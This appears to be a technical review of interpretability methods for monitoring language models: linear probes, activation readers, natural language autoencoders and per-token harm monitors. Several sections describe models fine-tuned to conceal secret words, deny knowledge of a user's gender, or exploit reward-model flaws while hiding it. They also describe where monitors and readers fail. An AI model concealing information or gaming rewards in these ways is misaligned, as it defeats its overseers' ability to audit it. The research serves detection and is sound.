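A layer stride skips layers the way a token stride skips tokens, which reduces both storage and the number of probe weights. With a stride of 4, a probe on Gemma 3 27B reads 16 layers instead of 62 and has 86,016 weights instead of 333,312.

A concatenated probe with a stride of 4 has one vector $v$ from the earlier formula for each block of four layers, instead of one for each layer. It misses a signal that one layer writes and another erases within the same block, but it can still use a signal that lasts from one block to the next. Broad plateaus like those in Gemma 3 suggest that neighbouring layers often hold much the same information, which favours a stride. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that every reduction in layers made their probes somewhat less robust, which is evidence against using one.

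Probing only every nth layer also reduces the compute needed for a layer sweep, but a fixed interval gives deeper models more layers to choose from. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) at first probed every fourth layer, then switched to twelve evenly spaced layers in every model.

### How a sweep inflates the score

The top score in a sweep is partly due to luck. Suppose all 80 layers of a model are equally good, and each measured AUROC has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the best of the 80 scores would be about 0.049 too high on average. Probing every fourth layer, 20 in total, would only reduce this error to about 0.037.

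In practice the errors are correlated, because every probe is scored on the same texts and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r = 0.9$, it falls to about 0.015 for 80 layers and 0.012 for 20. The inflation is also smaller if one layer really is much better than the rest.

*Character Information in Language Models* measured the effect by dividing its words into three groups. To avoid choosing and scoring a layer on the same words, it scored each group at the layer with the best accuracy on the other two. The peak accuracy over all layers was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than this estimate, depending on the task. An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion about whether a probe works, but it could easily reverse a comparison between two pooling rules.

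The standard remedy is to train the probes on one part of the texts, choose the layer on a second, and report the score on a third. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used the same dataset to choose among its 80 layers and to report its AUROCs. Its chosen probe scored 0.816 on that dataset, while random directions at the same layer scored 0.517. That gap is far too large to come from layer selection, and the study also tested its probes on other datasets.

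Confidence intervals can also leave out the problem. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* reports results for each non-English language at the layer where its probe performs best, with intervals computed by resampling the prompts. Such intervals include the uncertainty from choosing a layer only if the layer is chosen again for each resample.

A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen layer, but it can't fix a choice based on unsuitable data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) first used a general validation procedure to choose layers for two deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which gave layers 4 and 5. Both probes were weak or close to guessing on most of the study's tests. Choosing with role-play data instead gave layers 22 and 36. This raised the first probe's AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 on one test but lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 on another, where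 the probe ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

Layers that perform equally well on validation data can also perform differently on new data. When Kumar asked Gemma 3 27B to answer in styles such as pirate speech or sarcasm, a probe at layer 27 had an average AUROC of 0.485 across eight styles. In a later experiment that used a newly selected layer, 34, a probe trained on the same kind of unstyled data averaged 0.918. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer, but scores for the 4B model also rose, from 0.759 to 0.910, with no reported change of layer, so something else may have contributed. A researcher with several layers tied for best in a sweep can compare them on a second dataset unlike the first, or average their probes.

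## Language models trained to read activations

A linear probe predicts a single property, which the researcher sets by labelling the training data. An activation reader is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. The same reader can name a text's topic, guess a user's gender and describe an instruction from earlier in the conversation, without new labels for each question. The researcher still has to choose which layers and tokens to take the activations from.

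In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and trained a reader for it. Their training conversations start with an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the questions are about how the assistant behaves as a result. They take activations from layer 15, near the middle of the model, at every token in one part of the conversation, about 50 tokens. That part can be the instruction, the user's next message, or that message plus the reply. When they use a later part, they leave out the instruction's tokens so that the reader can't copy it.

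*LatentQA* leaves open how well a reader handles questions unlike those it was trained on. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists this as a challenge. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) addressed it by training their readers, which they call Activation Oracles, on a much broader mix of tasks.

### From activations to an answer

The reader is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, so the activations of the two models have the same width. Karvonen and colleagues use it as follows:

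1. Run the studied model on a text and save the activations at some of its tokens, all from one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the reader that contains the layer number, one placeholder token per saved activation, and a question. With question marks as placeholders, three activations from a film review might give "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the reader on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved activation to the residual stream at the matching placeholder.
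4. Let the reader's remaining layers run as usual and generate an answer.

Write $v_i$ for the $i$-th saved activation and $h_i$ for the reader's own activation at the matching placeholder. The insertion formula is

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

where the double bars stand for a vector's length. The added vector has the direction of the saved activation and the length of the placeholder's activation. If $h_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). A $v_i$ of (0, 2) gives the same result, so the reader loses the activation's length, which a linear probe can use. In exchange, one reader can handle activations from different layers, whose typical lengths differ, without any adjustment.

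Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the reader's activations at the placeholders became 100,000 times as long during training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a small further gain from doubling the length of the added vector.

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune the reader by adding a small set of weights to the studied model. They can switch these weights off to recover the studied model, so they can regenerate activations during training instead of storing them.

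### Sampling layers and tokens for training

The training set has about a million examples. Each one uses a single layer, with a third of the examples taken from each of three depths: 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model. The choice of tokens varies by task:

| Training task | Examples | Tokens the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the text just before or after | 600,000 | One token in half of the examples, a run of neighbouring tokens in the rest |
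| Answer a yes/no question about a text | 336,000 | One token in two-thirds of the examples, a run of 1 to 50 in the rest; both end 1 to 5 tokens before the end of the text |
| Answer a question about the assistant's instructions | 64,000 | A whole part of the conversation in half of the examples, a run of 1 to 3 tokens near its end in the rest |

For the first task, context prediction, the paper's main text describes runs of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and has the reader model predict 1 to 20 tokens on either side. The appendix gives a range of 1 to 50 for both, and only the appendix mentions that half of the examples use a single token. Because runs in the other half can also be one token long, slightly more than half of the million examples contain just one activation by the appendix's figures.

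This method chooses token positions at random, though it mostly draws single tokens and runs of consecutive tokens rather than scattered ones. Karvonen and colleagues vary the position because models trained to read activations from a single fixed position, such as the token just before the end marker, generalised poorly.

### Every token or one

They also tested, on four tasks, whether to provide the activations of every prompt token at test time or only the activation of one token where they expected to find the relevant information. In the first task, Gemma-2-9B has learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. In the second, it has learned to tailor its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. In the third, Llama-3.3-70B follows an encoded instruction that it won't reveal. In the fourth, a model has learned invented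 facts about fictional people, and the model reading its activations must report those facts when the prompt contains only a name.

The full sequence did better on every task except the secret word, where a single token, the start of the assistant's turn, did better. A reader trained only on Pan and colleagues' data found the word 4.4% of the time with the full sequence and 21.6% of the time with that one token. The prompt contains only a demand for the word, so most of its tokens have little to do with the answer. The model prepares its reply at the start of the turn, and Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma stores an upcoming choice at a nearby boundary token.

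On the gender task, accuracy was 97.0% with the full sequence and 99.5% with only the last ten tokens, which include the turn markers. So the full sequence isn't always the best input, but Karvonen and colleagues recommend it as a default because an auditor who doesn't know the right answers can't measure which positions work best.

The best layer also depended on the task. On yes/no questions about texts, accuracy was similar from 25% to 75% of depth, including at two depths absent from the reader's training data. It was much lower in the first 10%. On the three tasks with concealed information, activations from 75% of depth worked less well than those from the middle.

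### Several layers at once

All of these readers receive one layer at a time. Niclas Luick trained readers that receive several layers at once, with a separate placeholder for each layer at each token. On seven classification tasks outside the training data, three-layer readers based on Qwen3-4B were about 72% accurate, roughly 7 points better than the one-layer reader. The best six-layer reader reached 76.4%, more than 11 points better than the one-layer reader. The extra layers improved accuracy little or not at all on the training tasks.

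The largest improvements were in identifying a text's language and telling singular from plural. A model may represent such simple properties mostly in early layers, but the one-layer reader received only a middle layer. The gain may therefore come from access to a better layer rather than from combining layers, and Luick's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Luick then worked with Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues on *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which revises the training recipe and introduces AObench, a benchmark of 11 tasks with scores adjusted for guessing. On Qwen3-8B, performance peaked at layer 22 (62% of depth), which scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, the midpoint. Reading layers 21 to 25 together raised the score by about 0.05. Linear probes also improved when they read multiple layers.

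By these figures, the better single layer accounts for at most half of the benefit, although Bauer and colleagues write that a single layer at about 65% of depth provides most of it. Using five layers requires five placeholders per token, so 50 tokens take up 250 positions in the reader's prompt and training slows down. Changing the training questions improved the score more than changing the layers did. A new set of conversations alone raised it from 0.244 to 0.310, and all of the changes together raised it to 0.435.

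### Random subsets and longer inputs

Bauer and colleagues also changed which tokens the reader receives in training. Because their texts were long, they drew a random number of tokens at random positions instead of single tokens and unbroken runs. They found no significant difference in benchmark performance between the two schemes.

This is one of the few direct tests of a sampling scheme. The result is mildly surprising because scattered tokens should have a larger effective sample size than a run of the same length, and so might be expected to help. Bauer and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, so it could have missed a small gain. It also gives little evidence about which tokens to supply at test time, when a reader has to answer from whatever it receives.

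Using more tokens at test time clearly improved scores on an AObench task about backtracking, when a model that is reasoning in writing abandons its current approach. The reader has to explain why the model is about to backtrack, and a language model grades the explanation out of 5. The reader of Karvonen and colleagues averaged 1.26 with only the last token before the change and 2.10 with the last 50. For comparison, Bauer and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the full text and asked it the same question. The reader matched this baseline at about 20 tokens and beat it at 50, although 2.10 is still a poor score.

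Bauer and colleagues also found that readers hallucinated less as they received more tokens, with a roughly linear relationship. They suggest that the relevant information is spread over many activations.

Asking the same question several times also helps filter out false answers. On the secret-word task, a reader with one token was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers for each item and kept only items where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and the reader was right on 94.3% of them.

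### Describing one activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a single activation from a single layer and ask no question. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of the activation. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and predicts the original activation. Training both models reduces the squared distance between the activation $h$ and the prediction $\hat{h}$:

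$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

A description that preserves more of the activation allows a better prediction. This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of ordinary texts. They cut each text at a random point and pair its summary with the activation at the last remaining token. The verbaliser therefore learns from activations at arbitrary words rather than at turn markers or full stops.

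For the main evaluations on three Claude models, they read a layer two-thirds of the way up. The versions for open models use similar depths. *NLA Models*, a collection that the developer kitft posted on Hugging Face, lists layer 41 for Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 for Llama 3.3 70B, both about 66% of the way up. It also lists layer 32 for Gemma 3 12B and layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The choice of layer can determine what an audit finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training) and to conceal this. An autoencoder trained just below the middle layer produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model flaws, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual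 habits, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the reason behind them.

Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing the activations at every token of a long transcript is impractical. To test whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any description mentioned such a suspicion. This still requires generating about 25,000 tokens per transcript.

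Sampling tokens at random can also miss the relevant passage. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it wrote down its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. The suspicion took up only a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens. Sampling more tokens might not have been enough, though, because even the descriptions from tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

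Reading neighbouring tokens is still a useful check on a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the claims in the description of each text's last token and looked for them in the descriptions of the nine tokens before it. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

### Text inversion

A reader can answer a question correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text, without using anything else the activations hold. This is called text inversion. Suppose the text is "The city of Paris is in Italy." and the question is whether the statement is true. The reader can reconstruct the sentence from the activations and classify it using geographical facts learned in its own training. It would be right even if the studied model didn't represent truth at all, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the reader found it in the activations.

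A model trained to read activations can reconstruct the input text more easily when given activations from more tokens, because each activation carries information about its own word and the words before it. These models are also trained heavily on reconstruction; in Karvonen and colleagues' training set, the target is nearby text in 60% of the examples. They gave single tokens more weight in the classification data because many of those questions can be answered by reconstructing the text from a full sequence of activations.

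The benefits of longer inputs are therefore hard to interpret. The reader may do better with the full sequence than with one token, and may explain backtracking better from 50 tokens than from one, only because it can reconstruct more of the text. Hallucinations might become less frequent for the same reason, since a reader that recovers the text accurately has less to guess.

A monitor that only needs to flag dangerous text works just as well if its reader reconstructs the text from the activations, although an ordinary language model could read the text directly. But an answer based on reconstructed text misleads an auditor who is looking for something that a model represents but hasn't written.

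### Controlling for inversion

One way to rule out inversion is to ask about facts that aren't in the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced such a test, PersonaQA, which is the source of the task with fictional people. If the prompt is only "My name is Maria Silva", reconstructing it doesn't reveal her favourite food. On the original version of the test, LatentQA readers did not do significantly better than chance.

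Karvonen and colleagues built their own version and got somewhat better results. Their readers answered about 14% of the questions correctly for the open models, compared with about 5% for a model not trained as a reader, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The low scores may partly be due to the studied models, which correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about these people but only about 55% of yes/no questions, barely better than guessing. The secret-word results are also evidence against a pure inversion account, because the word never appears in the prompt.

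*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests the released Qwen3 readers on three problems where inversion can't help: predicting the answer to a sum before the model writes it, telling whether a user's stated preference swayed an argument that never mentions it, and identifying what is missing from an incomplete puzzle. The readers performed at or near chance on all three.

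In the last of these tests, the same short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", appeared in the studied model's reasoning about both complete and incomplete problems. The reader classified a phrase the same way for both kinds of problem in 53 of 54 cases.

Bauer and colleagues dispute part of this account. On a similar test of whether the user had swayed the model, they found that the original reader had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. It answered "No" to almost everything, but gave "Yes" a relatively higher score when that was the right answer. This bias toward "No" doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because the reader's AUROC on the earlier test was only 0.60. But that test used just 20 prompts, so the true value could be much higher.

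AObench includes a test that keeps the tokens the same and changes the context before them. For example, the word "Wait" might follow an arithmetic slip in one text and a misread question in another. A reader that recovers only the word has to give the same answer both times. Bauer and colleagues consider this test a relatively clean measure of whether the reader uses information specific to the activations, and they report a substantial improvement on it with their new recipe.

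A good score on this test shows that a reader uses more than just which tokens were supplied, but it doesn't fully rule out inversion. Attention has already carried information about the earlier text into those activations, so a reader could reconstruct the arithmetic slip and reason from that. There is some evidence of this from the original readers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that when researchers edited the reasoning before a backtracking point, the correct answers mostly restated keywords near the tokens the reader had received.

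A stricter control trains a second model on the same questions but gives it the preceding text instead of the activations. If the second model does as well as the reader, the activations add nothing for monitoring. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and found similar performance, but they were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. A simpler check is to give the reader the same question without any activations. This catches answers that come from the reader's own knowledge, as happened with questions about topics that Chinese models censor.

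Training can also discourage inversion. For the new conversations that raised the AObench score to 0.310, a language model split the studied model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The reader received activations only from the first part, so reconstructing that part's text was less useful, but any plan the studied model had already formed could help.

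### Readers compared with linear probes

For a single, well-defined label, there is little evidence that a reader is more accurate than a linear probe. Bauer and colleagues trained readers on narrow tasks about chains of thought, and the readers consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. A probe also takes far less compute to run. Readers are more useful for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its conclusion, for which a researcher has no labels and may not know the possible answers in advance.

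A reader can also fail to report information that a probe can still find. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate reader on each version's activations. They read layer 18 at every token of the response. For the versions that gave hints and had no ordinary chat data in their fine-tuning, the results were:

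| The reader's training activations came from | Exact word found |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% |

Training the reader on the matching model made it worse at finding the target word. Linear probes could still detect the word in the reader's own activations, so the reader had the information but didn't use it in its answer. One plausible explanation is that traces of the word were present throughout training but rarely helped to answer the questions, so the reader learned to ignore them.

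Bersia and Gaintseva also trained linear probes on the models that were hiding the words, with nearly perfect accuracy. But the training and test sets both included examples from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have identified the model rather than the word. Even so, the readers' failures mean an auditor can't treat a missing answer as evidence that the information is absent. A reader trained on the original model is a better starting point here than one trained on the suspect version.

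## Training per-token scores from labels on whole texts

A monitor that has to stop a harmful reply partway through needs a score at every token, but its training data usually has one label per text. The simplest way to train on these labels is to copy each text's label to all its tokens and apply the ordinary cross-entropy loss at each one, but this mislabels every harmless token in a harmful text.

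Cunningham and colleagues explain the problem with two texts that share a harmless opening. Suppose two conversations start with the same question and the same paragraph on the history of fertiliser. One reply goes on to explain how to make explosives from it, and the other goes on to crop yields. Because of causal attention, the activations throughout the opening are identical, so a probe must give both openings the same probability $p$ of harm. One copy has the label 1 and the other has the label 0, so their combined loss at each token is

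$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so training pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. If only a tenth of the texts with this opening turned harmful, training would push the score towards 0.1. Either way, the probe learns to predict how the text will end, but the monitor has to detect whether the harm has begun.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of labelling tokens to train a non-linear detector with about 16 million weights that reads Qwen3-8B's activations. The detector flags a reply if any token's score passes the threshold. When every token kept the reply's label throughout training, the detector produced 137 false alarms and 10 misses on one test set. Gradually replacing the copied labels with estimates of where the harm began resulted in 38 false alarms and 31 misses.

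Wei and colleagues took the estimates from the detector itself, recording after each pass through the data where the predicted risk rose within each harmful reply. If it rose by 0.2 at token 50, by 0.6 at token 80 and nowhere else, the fully revised targets would be 0 through token 49, 0.25 from token 50 through token 79, and 1 from token 80 onward. This method needs no extra labels, but if the detector misplaces the start of the harm, training on these targets could reinforce the error.

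### Smoothing the scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham and colleagues keep the whole-text label and change the loss instead. They start by averaging the probe's scores over a sliding window of $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}$$

As with rolling-mean pooling, a single stray high score then has little effect. The loss excludes the first 15 tokens because too few tokens come before them to fill a window.

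At each remaining token, they compute the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ between the text's label $y$ and the averaged score. They then weight these losses by a softmax of the averaged scores and add them up:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{n} a_t\, \ell(y, \bar{s}_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{s}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{u=M}^{n} e^{\bar{s}_u/\tau}}$$

They set the temperature $\tau$ to 1. A very high temperature would make the weights equal and bring back the original problem.

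The table applies this to two short texts with the same opening. The scores are averaged scores from a partly trained probe.

| Position | Harmful text: score | Harmful text: weight | Harmless text: score | Harmless text: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared opening) | −3 | 0.002 | −3 | 0.13 |
| 2 (shared opening) | −2 | 0.006 | −2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.12 | −2 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.87 | −3 | 0.13 |

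The opening gets less than 1% of the weight in the harmful text but half the weight in the harmless one, so the harmless text has far more influence on how the probe scores the opening. If these weights stayed fixed, the probability at which the two texts' influences balance would fall from 0.5 to about 0.016.

The same weights also increase the loss from a false alarm. For example, a harmless text might have 100 scored positions, 99 with an averaged score of −3 and one with a score of 3. That one position gets 80% of the weight, and the text's loss is 2.46, compared with 0.08 under equal weights. This larger penalty suits a streaming monitor, where a single flag blocks the rest of the reply.

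Softmax pooling, which McKenzie and colleagues tested, applies similar weights to the scores instead of the losses. It computes a single loss for the text, so only the pooled score has to match the label. In the 100-position example, the pooled score is 1.8 and its loss is 1.97. Cunningham and colleagues' loss is never lower than the pooled loss for the same scores and weights, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the score. Their loss also trains the individual scores that a streaming monitor will act on.

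In live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average:

$$m_t = \gamma s_t + (1-\gamma)\, m_{t-1}$$

An exponential moving average of the token scores requires storing one number per conversation, instead of the last 16 scores needed for a sliding-window average. With a weight of $\gamma = 0.1$ on the newest score, the latest 16 tokens carry about 81% of the total weight, so the two averages behave similarly. The moving average wasn't tried in training because the window already worked well.

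### How much the weighting helps

Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and softmax weighting with the same attacks and refusal rate as in their comparison of layers. Each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse.

The combination also beat a loss based on the highest score so far. That loss is closer to live use, where a flag can't be taken back, but like max pooling, it trains the probe on only the top-scoring token, which can make training difficult. Starting with the ordinary loss and gradually switching to the highest score also did worse than the combination.

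The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, compares different losses for training the same small attention-based probe on another model, using the same data and whole-text labels each time. The table gives token-level AUROCs on three test sets whose labels mark where the harm occurs.

| Weights in the loss | SingStreamBench | SingStreamBench-Full | FineHarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
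| Equal | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Softmax, after Cunningham and colleagues | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 | 0.948 |
| Softmax, phased in | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.948 |

Softmax weighting gains 0.030 to 0.036 on the two SingStreamBench sets but only 0.009 on FineHarm. The shared-opening argument predicts this difference, because many of the SingStreamBench replies are designed to have harmless text before the harm.

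The last row addresses a weakness that this loss may share with softmax pooling. Early in training, the probe's poor scores can put the most weight on the wrong tokens. *SingProbe Technical Report* therefore keeps the weights nearly equal until the predictions differ enough. This barely changed the average, which suggests that poor early scores do little lasting damage.

Even with this weighting, the scores still partly predict what comes next. *SingProbe* recorded the score at the end of each of 500 harmless openings, then had the model write eight continuations of each. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. A system could use these scores to steer away from harm before it appears, but a monitor that stops every reply with a high score would sometimes stop a harmless one.

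He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, raise a different objection. Softmax weighting concentrates training on a few high-scoring positions, so the probe may learn to react to technical words that also occur in legitimate chemistry or biology. They instead average the eight highest window scores and compute one loss from that average. For harmless texts, they add a penalty when high-scoring windows differ a lot from one another.

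The comparison used chemical-weapons requests and a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the softmax-weighted loss scored 78.9%, the eight-window average 81.0%, and the average with the penalty 81.7%. On Qwen3-8B, the scores were 73.5%, 75.5% and 76.2%, in the same order. The gains are modest, and on Llama they are about as large as the variation between training runs.

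A single keyword could also account for all eight windows. In He and colleagues' rule, windows can overlap, so one token with a very high score raises the scores of all 16 windows that include it.

### Labels for individual tokens

The alternative is to label the tokens themselves. *Try training token-level probes*, a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment with questions and one-sentence answers, including false ones such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the exact tokens that made an answer false, and a logistic regression on layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to predict the marks.

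On new answers of the same type, the probe mostly gave high scores to the wrong words and low scores to the rest, though it missed some wrong city names. Probes trained on the average activation or the last token gave more diffuse scores. A probe trained with the whole answer's label copied to every token did badly, as expected from the shared-opening argument.

Only about 100 question–answer pairs had usable token labels, and the probe didn't transfer reliably to statements in another format. Some errors also have no clear location. In "The human heart has two chambers", the word "two" becomes wrong only once "chambers" follows, so a probe reading "two" can't detect the error.

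Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, applied token labels on a much larger scale. They trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two groups as hallucinated. Their main results used about 25,000 labelled answers from five models.

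An entity's label can still be too broad. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, so copying the label to the whole phrase recreates the original problem on a smaller scale. They therefore combine two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} c_i\,\ell(y_i, s_i) + \omega\sum_{\text{entities } e} \ell\big(y_e, \max_{i \in e} s_i\big)$$

The first sum covers every token, with a weight $c_i$ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second uses only the highest score in each entity, so a false entity needs just one high-scoring token, while every token in a true entity must score low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from the first sum to the second. The first sum keeps early training stable, and the second then allows the probe to rely on the most informative token.

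On long factual answers, the linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.854 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.867 for Llama 3.3 70B. The best measure based on the models' uncertainty reached 0.760 and 0.714. At a 10% false-positive rate, the probes caught 59% and 65% of hallucinated entities, which Obeso and colleagues consider too low for production use.

### Cost, noise and location

Labelling long answers this way is expensive because a strong model has to search for evidence on many entities. Short trivia answers are much cheaper to label, but probes trained only on those scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many examples they had. Reusing labelled answers from another model is a better way to save money. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and it did about as well as one trained on Mistral's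 own answers, with differences of at most 0.02. Their training also fine-tuned the model the detector read, so the result may not carry over fully to linear probes.

Obeso and colleagues checked the labels by inserting 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling model found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities that hadn't changed. A human annotator agreed with its labels on 84% of a separate sample of 50.

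If label errors at these rates were otherwise random, a probe that perfectly separated true entities from false ones would have a measured AUROC of at most about 0.82, whatever share of the entities was false. The linear probes scored higher. This may be because the labels on real answers are cleaner than those on the test passages, or because the probes learned some of the labelling model's systematic errors, such as flagging real but obscure names.

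Harm is harder to locate than a false date because it often depends on how words combine. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) asked a language model to mark harmful words and found the results unreliable. For its dataset, FineHarm, it instead had a model label whole sentences, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, so the token labels are sentence labels applied only to those words. *SingProbe* found substantial noise in the token labels on manual inspection, which also makes the FineHarm column in the table above less reliable. For its own test sets, *SingProbe* had a model read each reply sentence by sentence and record where the reply first became unsafe.

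Training on token labels doesn't guarantee that a monitor will react at the right place. In *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies. Two safety models trained with token labels, one from Li and colleagues, tended to intervene well before that point. Fang and colleagues blame overfitting to keywords. But Li and colleagues designed their model to anticipate harm and stop replies early, so some of the gap is intentional. Both models are also full language models, and linear probes may behave differently.

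Token labels therefore seem most worthwhile when someone needs to find an error that has a clear location, such as an invented citation. For blocking harmful replies, whole-text labels are cheaper, and probes trained on them with softmax weighting already locate harm fairly well.

None of these studies directly compares token labels with whole-text labels, which would test this advice. *SingProbe* varies the loss but trains only on whole-text labels, while Obeso and colleagues train only on labelled entities. The LessWrong post comes closest. Its token-level probe, trained on 114 statements, classified whole statements better than a mean-pooled probe trained on more than 600. However, the two probes had different training and test splits, and the post didn't try the softmax-weighted loss. A fair test would train the same linear probe on the same texts with both kinds of label, then repeat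 the comparison at equal labelling cost, where whole-text labels could cover many more texts.

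## Whether the methods hold up on long inputs

The comparisons so far mostly use texts of a few hundred tokens, but a single prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash can contain about a million. Two pooling rules that work on short texts fail at that length. Taking the mean hides a short harmful passage among the harmless tokens around it, and taking the maximum raises false alarms because a long harmless text has so many tokens that could score high.

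### Dilution and false alarms

Suppose a text contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens that score 4 each, and all its other tokens score −1. For a text of $n$ tokens, the mean score is

$$\frac{50 \times 4 - (n - 50)}{n} = \frac{250}{n} - 1$$

The mean score falls to zero at 250 tokens, so a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the passage in any longer text. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because a harmless text averages −1 and the gap between the two kinds of text, $250/n$, shrinks as the text gets longer. If token scores also vary at random, independently and with a standard deviation of 1, the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the gap is $250/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations.

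The maximum doesn't shrink as the text grows. But if each harmless token independently has a chance $p$ of passing the threshold, a harmless text triggers a false alarm with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table shows both effects, with $p$ at one in a million.

| Tokens | Mean score with the harmful passage | Gap from harmless text, in standard deviations | False alarms from the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
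| 250 | 0 | 15.8 | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | −0.75 | 7.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −0.975 | 2.5 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | −0.9975 | 0.8 | 9.5% |
| 900,000 | −0.9997 | 0.3 | 59% |

Real scores are correlated, which makes the mean noisier and the gap even harder to detect. But correlation helps the maximum, because high scores on harmless text tend to cluster, producing fewer separate false alarms.

The maximum is also easier to fix. Cutting its false alarms at 900,000 tokens to 1% requires a $p$ of about one in 90 million. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold must rise from 4.75 to 5.6 standard deviations above the harmless average. The 50 harmful tokens score an average of 5 standard deviations above the harmless average, so at least one would almost certainly still exceed the threshold. However, real scores may produce far more extreme values than a normal distribution does, and short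 validation texts rarely contain enough tokens to measure an event that rare.

Attention pooling resists dilution up to a point. If $q \cdot x_t$ is 5 higher at the harmful tokens than elsewhere, their share of the weight is

$$\frac{50\,e^5}{50\,e^5 + (n - 50)}$$

The passage gets 89% of the weight at 1,000 tokens but only 0.8% at 900,000, where the pooled score is −0.96. To give it half the weight at that length, the difference would have to be about 9.8. Training on short texts does little to push the difference that high, because a smaller one already keeps the loss low.

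Averaging also weakens what a probe learns from each long text. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) analyse a small hallucination detector, assuming that only $s$ of a text's $T$ tokens carry any signal. The gradient sets the size of a training step, and they show that its squared length is larger under max pooling than under the mean by a factor on the order of $(T/s)^2$. With 50 informative tokens in 1,000, $(T/s)^2$ is 400. This comparison covers a single positive text at fixed weights, so it doesn't prove that a max-pooled probe trains faster overall.

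### Moving averages and appended questions

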